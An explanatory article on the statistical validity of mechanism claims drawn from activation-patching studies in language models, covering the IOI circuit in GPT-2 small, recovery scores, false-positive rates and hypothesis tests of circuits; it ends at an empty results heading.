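# Statistical Validity of Mechanism Claims in Activation-Patching Studies

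## Activation patching and the claims drawn from it

Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. An experimenter runs the network on one input, copies an internal value (an activation), inserts it into a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the part of the network that produced the activation probably helps determine the output. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Researchers have used it to trace gender bias in language models, to find where a model stores facts, and to map the parts that carry out small, well-defined tasks.

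Conclusions from activation patching usually go further than the measurements. "This head copies the name" and "these heads carry the answer" are mechanism claims, or statements about how the network computes. Each rests on a finite number of patches on a chosen set of prompts, so it can be false even when the experimenter measured every effect correctly. A confidence interval shows how precisely an effect was measured, but it does not give the false-positive rate, which is how often researchers would assert a mechanism claim when it is false.

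### One patch, step by step

Much of the recent work on the reliability of patching still uses an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect-object identification (IOI).

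GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the sentence, and MLPs transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A component is any part that an experimenter can patch, such as a head, an MLP or a connection between two of them.

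Patching also requires a numerical measure of the output. The network gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the usual measure on IOI is the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 generated sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting cancels out the effect of any component that raises both logits equally because it registers only that some name should come next.

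One patch takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and saves the output of one component, say an attention head in layer 9.
2. In the corrupted run, the sentence becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, turns negative.
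3. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites that one head's output with the saved one. Every later layer recomputes from the altered value.

Recovery expresses the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit differences are 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. Recovery is (1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the corrupted logit difference unchanged and 1 if it restores the clean value.

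Recovery on a single prompt can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the clean and corrupted differences are close, the denominator is small, and a modest change in the patched run can give a recovery of 4 or −2. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0, which hides any overshoot.

An intermediate score can also come from a patch that merely damages the model. With the numbers above, a patch that erased all information about both names would leave a logit difference of zero, which the formula would score as a recovery of 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that such a patch looks like partial success because it lowers the wrong answer's logit, and recommends checking the two logits separately.

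### Exploring and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of activation patching. In exploratory patching, the experimenter patches components one at a time, often sweeping over every head in the model, to get an idea of which ones are involved in a behaviour. Confirmatory patching tests an already proposed circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour, by patching many components at once.

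A sweep over GPT-2 small means 144 single-head patches, each averaged over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda ran one on IOI with 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average head's. With the name swap described above and logit difference as the measure, they picked up three of the four heads in one important class of the published circuit and only one of the three in another. (Which heads turn up also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.)

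Wang and colleagues had needed a good deal more than a sweep to find that circuit. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that lets a patch act only along chosen connections, and inspected what each head attended to. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes, three of which do the main work:

- Duplicate Token heads detect that a name has already appeared ("John", in the example).
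- S-Inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass that information on and so steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name Mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The other four classes supply related signals, push against the right answer, or stand in for Name Movers when those fail.

Sweeps have a further weakness, described in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026). If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether it would still do so after an earlier head had changed, because this method does not test combinations in which the experimenter has set both heads independently. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations for S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads, forcing the Name Mover's output to chosen values. In the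 median run, the Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the worst single combination in a run was typically off by 17.4%. The single-head results therefore carry over rather well for this pair of classes, but an ordinary sweep would not have shown that.

Researchers confirm a circuit by testing it as a whole. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their 26 with its average over sentences that mention three unrelated names, which removes the information the task needs but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a model trained on proteins, setting everything outside the proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the remainder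 reproduces the behaviour.

Good faithfulness was a fairly weak result. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit, without the stand-in heads and the heads that push the wrong way, and it matched the full model about as closely. They also compared the circuit and the model after removing the same heads from both. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for sets that would drive them apart, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently uses more than the circuit's 26 heads for IOI.

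### Enough, and needed

The direction of a patch matters as much as its target. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy network to show why the two tests are not equivalent.

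Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right input. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, so an experimenter who only restores components one at a time will miss both. If C instead needs the right input from just one of them, restoring either is enough and removing either alone does no harm, so an experimenter who only removes components one at a time will miss both.

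Real attention heads behave like the second network. Asiaee restored only the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and found an average recovery of 0.96. Wang and colleagues had earlier removed all three, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. The three heads are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, even though the model can do it almost as well without them.

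Three heads can restore what a circuit of 26 is supposed to do because a late head's saved output already reflects the work of earlier heads. In the clean run, the Name Movers received correct signals from the S-Inhibition heads, which had received theirs from the Duplicate Token heads, and the patch carries over the effects of all these signals. Restoring therefore finds what Heimersheim and Nanda call a cross-section of the circuit. Patching more of the circuit adds little, since Asiaee's recovery rose only from 0.964 with three heads to 0.972 with thirteen.

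Some recent work, such as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), reports separate scores for sufficiency and necessity. Saying only that a head "matters" doesn't tell the reader which of the two the experimenter tested.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers commonly draw four kinds of conclusions from patching experiments. These differ greatly in strength, and each kind after the first requires evidence that the previous one does not.

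The weakest claim drawn from activation patching is that a patch changes the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced what the three Name Mover heads send directly to the output with activations from sentences about unrelated people, the logit difference dropped sharply. This is an effect claim, a statement about the size of a measured quantity, and it does not establish whether other heads do the same job.

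A further claim is that a set of heads is sufficient, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026) define precisely in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They take a base prompt and a donor prompt with different right answers, and replace the heads' outputs at the last word of the base prompt with their outputs on the donor prompt. The replacement succeeds if the model then ranks the donor prompt's answer above the base prompt's. A set is sufficient if it succeeds on more than a stated share of prompts, for example 90%. In GPT-2 small, some sets of three heads are sufficient by this definition. Sufficiency here means that a measured success rate exceeds a stated threshold, but readers tend to take away the mechanism claim that "these heads carry the answer".

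A stronger claim is that no smaller set is sufficient, which requires showing that every smaller set fails. He and colleagues tested all 144 single heads of GPT-2 small and all 10,296 pairs, and none passed at the 90% threshold, so the smallest sufficient set has three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting points, exactly one pair was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set. The "minimality" test in Wang and colleagues' paper requires only that each head make a noticeable difference in at least one setting, sometimes as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

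The strongest claim is that a head performs a named function, as the label "Name Mover" implies. Patching can show that a head's output makes a difference on these prompts, but the claim that a head copies names is also about what the output contains and what the head would do with names in general. The main evidence for the Name Mover label therefore came from a different test. Wang and colleagues took the network's internal state at a name's position, passed it through the head's own weights as though the head were attending only to that name, and converted the result into scores for the next word. They then counted how often the name was among the top five. It was there more than 95% of the time for all three Name Movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Other labels in the circuit have had less scrutiny. Wang and colleagues write that they skipped further checks on the Duplicate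 Token and Induction heads for lack of time.

Authors can easily claim more than their experiments support, mostly through their choice of words. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with what the method can establish. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence. One common pattern was to present a patching result as "the" circuit for a behaviour, when the experiment had shown only that changing those components changes the output. The estimate of half comes from a pilot study that graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely out of habit. It does not indicate how many of the claims are false.

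### Where chance enters

Nothing so far has involved probability, and it isn't obvious that it should. Asiaee points out that the network is deterministic for a fixed prompt and patch. Rounding error is a small exception. Asiaee and colleagues found that the same intervention, evaluated twice at reduced numerical precision, can give different results on about one prompt pair in 1,000. Kadu and colleagues measured this noise by rerunning their patches in a different order and batch size, and found that it mattered only for heads whose effects were already close to zero.

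The randomness comes from what the experimenter samples, beginning with the prompts. A claim about IOI concerns sentences of that kind in general, and there are too many to run. The 12 templates and 149 names that He and colleagues used already allow more than 260,000 sentences. Even with full access to the network's weights, an experimenter has to run a patch to find out how often it succeeds. For one analysis, He and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by treating 2,048 prompt pairs as the whole population, so their success rates are exact only for those pairs.

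Activation-patching studies sample the replacement activations as well as the prompts. The activations can come from a donor sentence with randomly picked names, an average over a sample of sentences, or, in some older work, a run with random noise added to the input. Patching the same head on the same prompt can have a large effect with one donor and a small one with another, so a reported effect is an average over donors as well as over prompts.

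The choice of components can also depend on which prompts were sampled. Nobody can test every subset of 144 heads, so researchers use a sample of prompts to search for promising candidates. He and colleagues used 1,024 prompt pairs to choose the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, then scored all 16,384 subsets of those 14 on the 2,048 separately drawn pairs. Another 1,024 pairs might have led them to choose different heads. If they had scored the subsets on the same pairs they used to choose the heads, any head that looked influential by chance on those pairs would have had the same advantage in the scoring.

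## A false-positive rate for a claim and a confidence interval for an effect

Suppose an experimenter chooses a set of heads, then draws 100 new pairs of base and donor prompts and patches the heads' outputs from each donor prompt into its base prompt. The model switches to the donor's answer on 93 of the 100 pairs. The experimenter wants to make two claims. The effect claim is that the patch succeeds more than 90% of the time over all prompts of this kind. The mechanism claim is that these heads carry the answer. Either claim could be false, and the experimenter needs to calculate the risk of wrongly asserting each one separately.

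### Testing the effect claim

The 100 pairs are only a sample, so the success rate over all such pairs (the true rate) may not be 0.93. Accepting the claim because 93 is more than 90 relies on a plug-in estimate, which treats the sample rate as the true rate and is often wrong. If the true rate is exactly 0.9, which makes the claim false, a sample of 100 still contains 91 or more successes 45% of the time. He et al. measured this kind of error on real language models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the score of the best available set of heads, so any claim to have cleared it was false. Estimates from 100 prompts still cleared it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts cleared it 16% of the time.

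A hypothesis test starts from the null hypothesis, the set of situations in which the claim is false. Here that means every true rate of 0.9 or less. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis held, of a result at least as favourable to the claim as the one observed. Among rates up to 0.9, it is 0.9 itself that makes high scores likeliest, so the experimenter only has to work out how often a set with a true rate of 0.9 would score 93 or better:

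$$p = \sum_{k=93}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{100-k} \approx 0.21$$

If the true success rate were exactly 0.9, about one in five samples of 100 would still contain 93 or more successes, so observing 93 is weak evidence that the rate is above 0.9.

The calculation behind the 0.21 assumes that the claim is false, so the 0.21 can't be the probability that the claim is false, though many people would read it that way. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this error first in a list of 25 common misinterpretations. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and still found widespread misunderstandings in every group, from students to people who teach statistical methods.

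To turn the p-value into a decision, the experimenter fixes a cut-off α, usually 0.05, before collecting any data, and asserts the claim only if the p-value is at most α. The test has level α, meaning that the probability of asserting the claim is at most α when the null hypothesis is true. With 100 prompts and α = 0.05, asserting the claim requires at least 96 successes, because 95 gives a p-value of 0.058. Since the number of successes must be a whole number, the probability of wrongly asserting the claim at a true rate of 0.9 is about 2.4%, below the 5% allowed.

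The p-value and the significance level have different origins. Lytsy and colleagues recount that Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in a single case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule that would control how often its users went wrong in the long run. A false-positive rate belongs to Neyman and Pearson's approach. It describes how an experimenter's procedure performs over many possible samples, not how strong the evidence is in any one result.

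Power is the probability that the test asserts the claim when the claim is true, and it depends on how far the true rate is above 0.9. If the true rate is 0.97, a score of 96 or more occurs 82% of the time. If it is 0.93, that happens only 16% of the time, so an experimenter using 100 prompts would usually fail to establish the claim even though it is true of the heads being tested.

### The same test as an interval

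A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that must capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. For 93 successes in 100, the exact interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.97. The 95% describes the procedure, since any particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. According to Greenland and colleagues, Neyman made this point repeatedly.

"Exact" here means that the method uses the binomial probabilities themselves. The textbook shortcut replaces them with a bell curve and gives 0.88 to 0.98, where the lower end is a little too high. At a score of 100 out of 100, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items and found that bell-curve intervals are unreliable when there are few items, while two alternatives remained reliable.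 Patching studies often use samples of about this size, and they can use the exact interval because success on a prompt is a yes-or-no outcome.

Confidence intervals and tests present the same calculation in two ways. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the link to Neyman's 1937 work. An experimenter who tests every possible value of the true rate and keeps those the test doesn't reject gets a confidence interval. The exact interval for 93 successes contains 0.9, which means the sample doesn't rule out 0.9.

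To support the claim "above 0.9", the experimenter needs only a lower limit that falls below the true rate in at least 95% of samples. That limit is about 0.87 for 93 successes and about 0.91 for 96. The rule "assert the claim if the lower limit is above 0.9" is a test of level 0.05. If the claim is false, the true rate is 0.9 or less, so the experimenter asserts the claim only when the lower limit is above the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of samples. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general version of the argument.

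A confidence interval therefore bounds the false-positive rate of a claim about an effect. Asiaee relies on this to certify recovery. The experimenter stops once the interval's lower limit reaches the target, and uses confidence sequences so that checking the data repeatedly does not inflate the false-positive rate.

The argument does assume that the experimenter chose the set of heads and the threshold in advance. Suppose that the experimenter instead tried 20 sets, each on its own sample of 100 prompts, and reported the best. If all 20 truly sit at 0.9, "above 0.9" is false of every one of them, but the chance that at least one scores 93 or better is

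$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{20} \approx 0.99$$

So an experimenter should expect roughly the score that opened this section from a modest search through sets that all fail to clear the threshold. Even with a stricter cutoff of 96 for each set, there is almost a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A reader can correct for the search only if the paper discloses how many sets the experimenter tried.

### Rival mechanisms as the null hypothesis

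The mechanism claim has a different null hypothesis. The claim that these heads carry the answer can be false even if the true rate is 0.93 or 0.99.

He and colleagues paired base and donor prompts that both mention Mary first and John second, and differ only in which name is repeated. The base prompt ends "John gave a drink to" and calls for "Mary". The donor ends "Mary gave a drink to" and calls for "John". If the heads carry the name "John", copying their outputs from the donor run to the base run makes the model answer "John". But under a rival mechanism, the heads might carry only a pointer, something like "the answer is the second name", which a later part of the network uses to look up the name. Because the second name is John in both prompts, copying the pointer also makes the model answer "John".

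The false-positive rate of a mechanism claim is the largest probability of asserting the claim under any rival mechanism. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of mechanisms that make the claim false, and $P_m(\text{assert})$ for the probability that an experimenter who follows a stated procedure, from sampling the prompts to writing the sentence, ends up asserting the claim if the network works by mechanism $m$. Then

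$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sup_{m \in \mathcal{H}} P_m(\text{assert})$$

where "sup" means the largest value, or the value that the probabilities approach if none is largest. Statisticians call this quantity the size of a test, and Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, define it in the same way for any two sets of models. The certificates of He and colleagues must keep it at or below α however long the experiment runs.

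Probabilities under other mechanisms are meaningful even though GPT-2 small is one fixed network, because the experimenter doesn't know how it works. For any mechanism, the experimenter can ask how often a fresh sample of prompts and donors would have led to the same published sentence if the network worked that way. The definition takes the worst case because an average would require the probability of each rival mechanism, which nobody knows.

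Under this definition, the false-positive rate also cannot be computed until someone specifies which mechanisms belong in $\mathcal{H}$. Researchers disagree about how broad this set should be, and a critic can nearly always think of another rival. A reported false-positive rate is therefore incomplete unless the paper names the rivals.

### A rival with the same patching data

Suppose that the truth and one rival give every possible set of patching results the same probability. The experimenter's decision depends only on those results, so it comes out the same way equally often in both cases:

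$$P_{\text{rival}}(\text{assert}) = P_{\text{truth}}(\text{assert})$$

The right-hand side is the power. The left-hand side can't exceed the false-positive rate, because the rival belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, so the false-positive rate is at least as large as the power.

Suppose an experimenter writes "these heads carry the answer" whenever the test of "above 0.9" comes out positive. If the true rate is 0.97, this happens 82% of the time, whether the heads carry the name or they carry a pointer and the patch works equally well. The mechanism claim therefore has a false-positive rate of at least 82%, although the test has a level of 5%. The 5% covers only true rates up to 0.9. Under the pointer mechanism the true rate is 0.97, so a positive result correctly supports the effect claim. It is a mistake to apply the 5% to the mechanism claim as well. Lytsy and colleagues mention a general form of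 this error, the belief that rejecting a null hypothesis affirms the theory that led to the test.

Running more prompts makes the estimate of the effect more precise but raises the false-positive rate for the mechanism claim. Suppose the true rate is 0.93 under both the claimed mechanism and its rival. With 100 prompts, the experimenter asserts the mechanism claim 16% of the time under either mechanism. With 1,000 prompts, a typical score is 930, the confidence interval narrows to between 0.91 and 0.95, and the p-value drops below 0.001. The experimenter now asserts the claim roughly 95% of the time under either mechanism.

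Making the procedure stricter does not solve the problem, because the inequality works in both directions. A procedure that asserts the claim at most 5% of the time when the rival is true also asserts it at most 5% of the time when the claim is true. He and colleagues prove this for their certificates at every sample size. An experimenter could do as well by ignoring the network and asserting the claim at random 5% of the time.

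Bertanha and Moreira trace results of this type to the 1950s. In one of the earliest, Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that if a quantity may follow practically any distribution, no test of whether its mean is zero can have more power than its false-positive rate, because a value too rare to appear in the sample can still be large enough to shift the mean. This problem can therefore affect claims about effects too. Unclipped recovery is such a quantity. Clipping removes the problem, but the claim is then about the clipped score.

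More prompts can help distinguish the true mechanism from a rival that gives slightly different data. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 shows that a test's power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two mechanisms, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of results. *Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (2026) uses this theorem as its benchmark. If the patch succeeds at a rate of 0.93 under the truth and 0.90 under the rival, the distance is about 0.41 with 100 prompts and about 0.91 with 1,000. If the two rates are equal and the outcomes on different prompts are independent, the distance is zero with any number of prompts. He et al. base their account of what a certificate requires on a related measure, the information distance to the nearest rival.

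Distinguishing a mechanism from its exact twin requires a different experiment. In the pointer example, the experimenter could change the donor prompt to "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The donor's answer is still "John", but John is now the first name. Heads that carry the name would still push the model towards "John". Heads that carry a pointer would now direct the model to the first name in the base prompt, which is Mary, so the patch would fail. A few of these pairs would distinguish the two mechanisms better than any number of the original pairs.

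Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, proves a version of this for a different use of patching. In Tai's experiments, misleading text around a maths problem pushes a language model off its correct answer, and the experimenter then copies in a hidden state from a run without that text. If the correct answer comes back, the obvious explanation is that the copied state carried it. Another is that the misleading text's effect is so fragile that random numbers inserted at the same layer would have disrupted it just as well. Patches from the clean run have the same success rate in both cases. Tai shows that any fixed rule for choosing between the two explanations from these patches alone must therefore be wrong in one case, even if the experimenter knows the success rates exactly. Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case probability of error to one half, but no lower.

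If the experimenter also patches in random numbers, a large enough sample can distinguish the two readings, which the original design could never do. By Tai's bound, $2\ln(2/\alpha)/\Delta^2$ paired patches are enough, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the true difference in success rates and the margin that separates the two readings. For a distance of ten percentage points and α = 0.05, this is a modest 740 pairs or so.

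These rivals came from thinking about particular tasks, but Kadu and colleagues give a general method for constructing them. It starts with any mechanism that fits the patching data and adds a term that equals zero at every internal state the patches reach. The new mechanism makes the same predictions for the experiment already run, but can differ from the original at every other state. The method alone doesn't show whether a trained network ever contains such a rival.

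### The share of asserted claims that are false

A reader of the interpretability literature might reasonably want to know what share of the mechanism claims that researchers assert is false. The false-positive rate is instead the probability that experimenters assert a claim, given that it is false.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, shows how far apart the two can be. Imagine 1,000 tests at level 0.05 with power 0.8, and suppose that 10% of the tested claims are true. Of the 900 false claims, 5% pass, which makes 45. Of the 100 true claims, 80 pass. Researchers then assert 125 claims, and 45 of them, or 36%, are false. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the tested claims are true,

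$$\text{share false} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + \text{power}\cdot\pi}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If half of the tested claims are true, the share falls to 6%. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected that the 36% rests on Colquhoun's choice of 10%, and calculated that scientists whose hypotheses are right 55% of the time already get the 5% they thought they were getting. That is correct arithmetic, and it leaves open what the real value of $\pi$ is. For claims about circuits nobody knows, and it must vary a great deal with how the claim arose. A hypothesis that an experimenter has reasoned towards for months is a better bet than a pair of heads picked from a list. In each of He and colleagues' five retrained models, only one pair in 10,296 was sufficient. (Most of the other pairs presumably fall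 so far short of 90% that they would pass a test much less often than its level allows, which helps.)

The share of asserted claims that are false also depends on the test's power. For example, suppose the test that requires 96 successes out of 100 is applied to candidate sets of which 10% have a true rate above 0.9 and the rest have a true rate of exactly 0.9. If the sets above 0.9 have a true rate of 0.97, about 21% of the asserted claims are false. If they have a true rate of 0.93, 57% are false, because the test misses most of them while passing as many of the sets at 0.9 as before.

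Colquhoun called the 36% a false discovery rate, which fits the usual definition of that term as the expected share of false claims among those asserted. Colquhoun (2015) wrote in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that "false-positive rate" might have been the better term, since people associate "false discovery rate" with corrections for multiple comparisons. The false-positive rate in Colquhoun's example would be 36% in that usage but is 5% under the definition above, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

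These shares all depend on the test distinguishing true claims from false ones at least some of the time. Suppose instead that researchers test 1,000 mechanism claims, of which 100 are true, and that for each of the 900 false ones, the actual mechanism produces the same patching data as the claimed mechanism would. Researchers using a procedure with power 0.8 would then assert 80 of the true claims and 720 of the false ones. Of the 800 asserted claims, 90% would be false, the same share as before any patching.

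## Testing a circuit against random circuits

Almost every circuit claim faces the rival explanation that many other subsets of the network would reproduce the behaviour about as well. Researchers can check this by drawing random subsets and scoring them the same way as the proposed circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned this comparison into formal tests and applied them to circuits from the literature.

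### Scores without error rates

Earlier criteria for confirming a circuit had no error rates. Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by its faithfulness, minimality and completeness. They defined completeness as how well the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same heads. Shi and colleagues point out that a faithfulness score is hard to judge without a reference point. Fully testing completeness and minimality would also require checking every subset of the circuit, and there are far too many to try, so a circuit can look complete because the search missed the subsets where it fails.

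Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, comes closer to testing a mechanism. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the network computes, then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap makes no difference. For instance, if a node computes only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for 8. The hypothesis fails if the network's average error rises.

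A false hypothesis can pass this check. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list. Half the time the value stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time the error drops to 0, and a quarter of the time it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Looking at the lists one by one would have exposed it. A commenter on the article wrote that "false hypotheses can make true predictions", and described scrubbing as a way to compute a prediction that the hypothesis makes.

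### Five tests

Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output. To run a circuit alone, they replace the activations on every other edge, either with zeros or with activations from a prompt with its key words swapped (token replacement). To knock a circuit out, they replace the activations on its own edges and keep the rest of the network, its complement. They measure faithfulness by the squared gap between the circuit's task score and the model's, averaged over prompts.

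The tests have the following parts, with the thresholds that the paper uses:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Conclusion on rejecting the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Distance between the observed share and one half | The circuit and the model are not equivalent |
| Independence | The complement's scores have no relation to the model's scores | HSIC, a measure of any relation between two lists of scores, linear or not | The complement still holds information about the task |
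| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a useless edge does, over 90% of the time | Share of useless edges whose removal matters less | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | The circuit is more faithful than over 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Knocking the circuit out does more damage than knocking out a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Knocking the circuit out does more damage over 90% of the time |

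### When the null hypothesis is a good circuit

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. The level α therefore limits how often a good circuit fails. Readers of interpretability papers worry instead about type II errors, in which a bad circuit passes, and α does not limit how often those occur.

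With 20 prompts and α = 0.05, the equivalence test rejects a circuit only if it outscores the model on 3 prompts or fewer, or on 17 or more. A circuit that outscores the model on just 25% of all prompts, which is well outside the permitted range, would still pass 77% of the time. With 200 prompts, it would hardly ever pass. An experimenter can therefore get a poor circuit to pass by collecting less data, whereas a test should encourage collecting more.

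Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study type II errors for equivalence and independence. They also write that passing one of these tests "provides strong evidence" for the ideal, but that is true only if the test seldom misses a bad circuit. The equivalence test can miss bad circuits at any sample size, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half therefore passes, while one that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails.

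To test independence, the experimenter computes HSIC between the two lists of scores, then repeatedly shuffles one list to break the pairing, recomputing HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger HSIC than the real pairing. A high p-value can mean that the complement contains no information about the task, or that there were too few prompts to detect the information that remains.

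Minimality needs a supply of useless edges for comparison, and nobody knows in advance which edges of a real circuit are useless. Shi and colleagues manufacture some. They draw a random path from the network's input to its output, add it to the circuit to make an "inflated" circuit, and assume that the extra path contributes nothing. They then remove one randomly chosen new edge and record the average change in the task score,

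$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\bigr|$$

where $s$ is the task score for prompt $x$ with right answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit $C$ without edge $e$. Repeating this 1,000 times (10,000 for the two GPT-2 circuits) shows how much the score moves when an edge that supposedly does nothing disappears. Each edge of the real circuit has to beat 90% of those changes, with a Bonferroni correction for testing many edges.

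A useless edge could pass even with more draws. If it behaves like the manufactured ones, its effect has a 10% chance of being in their top tenth, in which case the edge counts as necessary.

Testing edges one at a time also establishes only a weak form of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits in which removing any one component breaks faithfulness from circuits that are the smallest possible. A circuit can meet the weaker standard even if a smaller subset of its edges would also be faithful. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that single-edge tests cannot rule this out. It exhaustively tested subsets of the 19 circuits small enough to allow it, 5,952 in total.

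### When the null hypothesis is an ordinary circuit

For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, so α limits the error a sceptical reader cares about, which is mistaking such a circuit for a special one. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks from the input to the output and adding each path until the circuit reaches a chosen size. Using whole paths makes the comparison fairer than picking edges one at a time, because an edge that is not on a path to the output cannot affect it.

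They draw 100 random circuits and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. The candidate would beat some share $q$ of all possible draws, and the null hypothesis is that $q$ is at most a chosen value $q^*$, here 0.9. If $q$ is exactly 0.9, the number of wins follows the same binomial distribution as the number of successes on 100 prompts in the earlier example. With α = 0.05, rejecting the null hypothesis therefore requires at least 96 wins in the 100 comparisons. A candidate that would beat 93% of all possible draws will usually fall short.

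The number of random circuits also limits how strong a claim the test can support. Even 100 wins out of 100 gives a p-value of 0.37 against $q^* = 0.99$, because a candidate that beats 99% of random circuits has a 37% chance of winning all 100 comparisons. Winning all 100 supports the claim that the candidate beats about 97% of random circuits. A claim of 99% requires at least 299 draws, and with exactly 299 the candidate must win every one.

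The experimenter can make the test harder by letting the random circuits be larger than the candidate. If they are large enough, many of them will contain the whole candidate, and the candidate can't be expected to beat those. Shi and colleagues suggest that if a fraction η of the random circuits contain the candidate, $q^*$ should be at most 1 − η.

The test for partial necessity uses the same count, but with the circuits knocked out. Researchers can draw the random circuits from the candidate's complement to test whether the candidate's edges matter more than the edges outside it. They can also draw them from the whole model, but then some will share edges with the candidate.

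### Results for the six circuits

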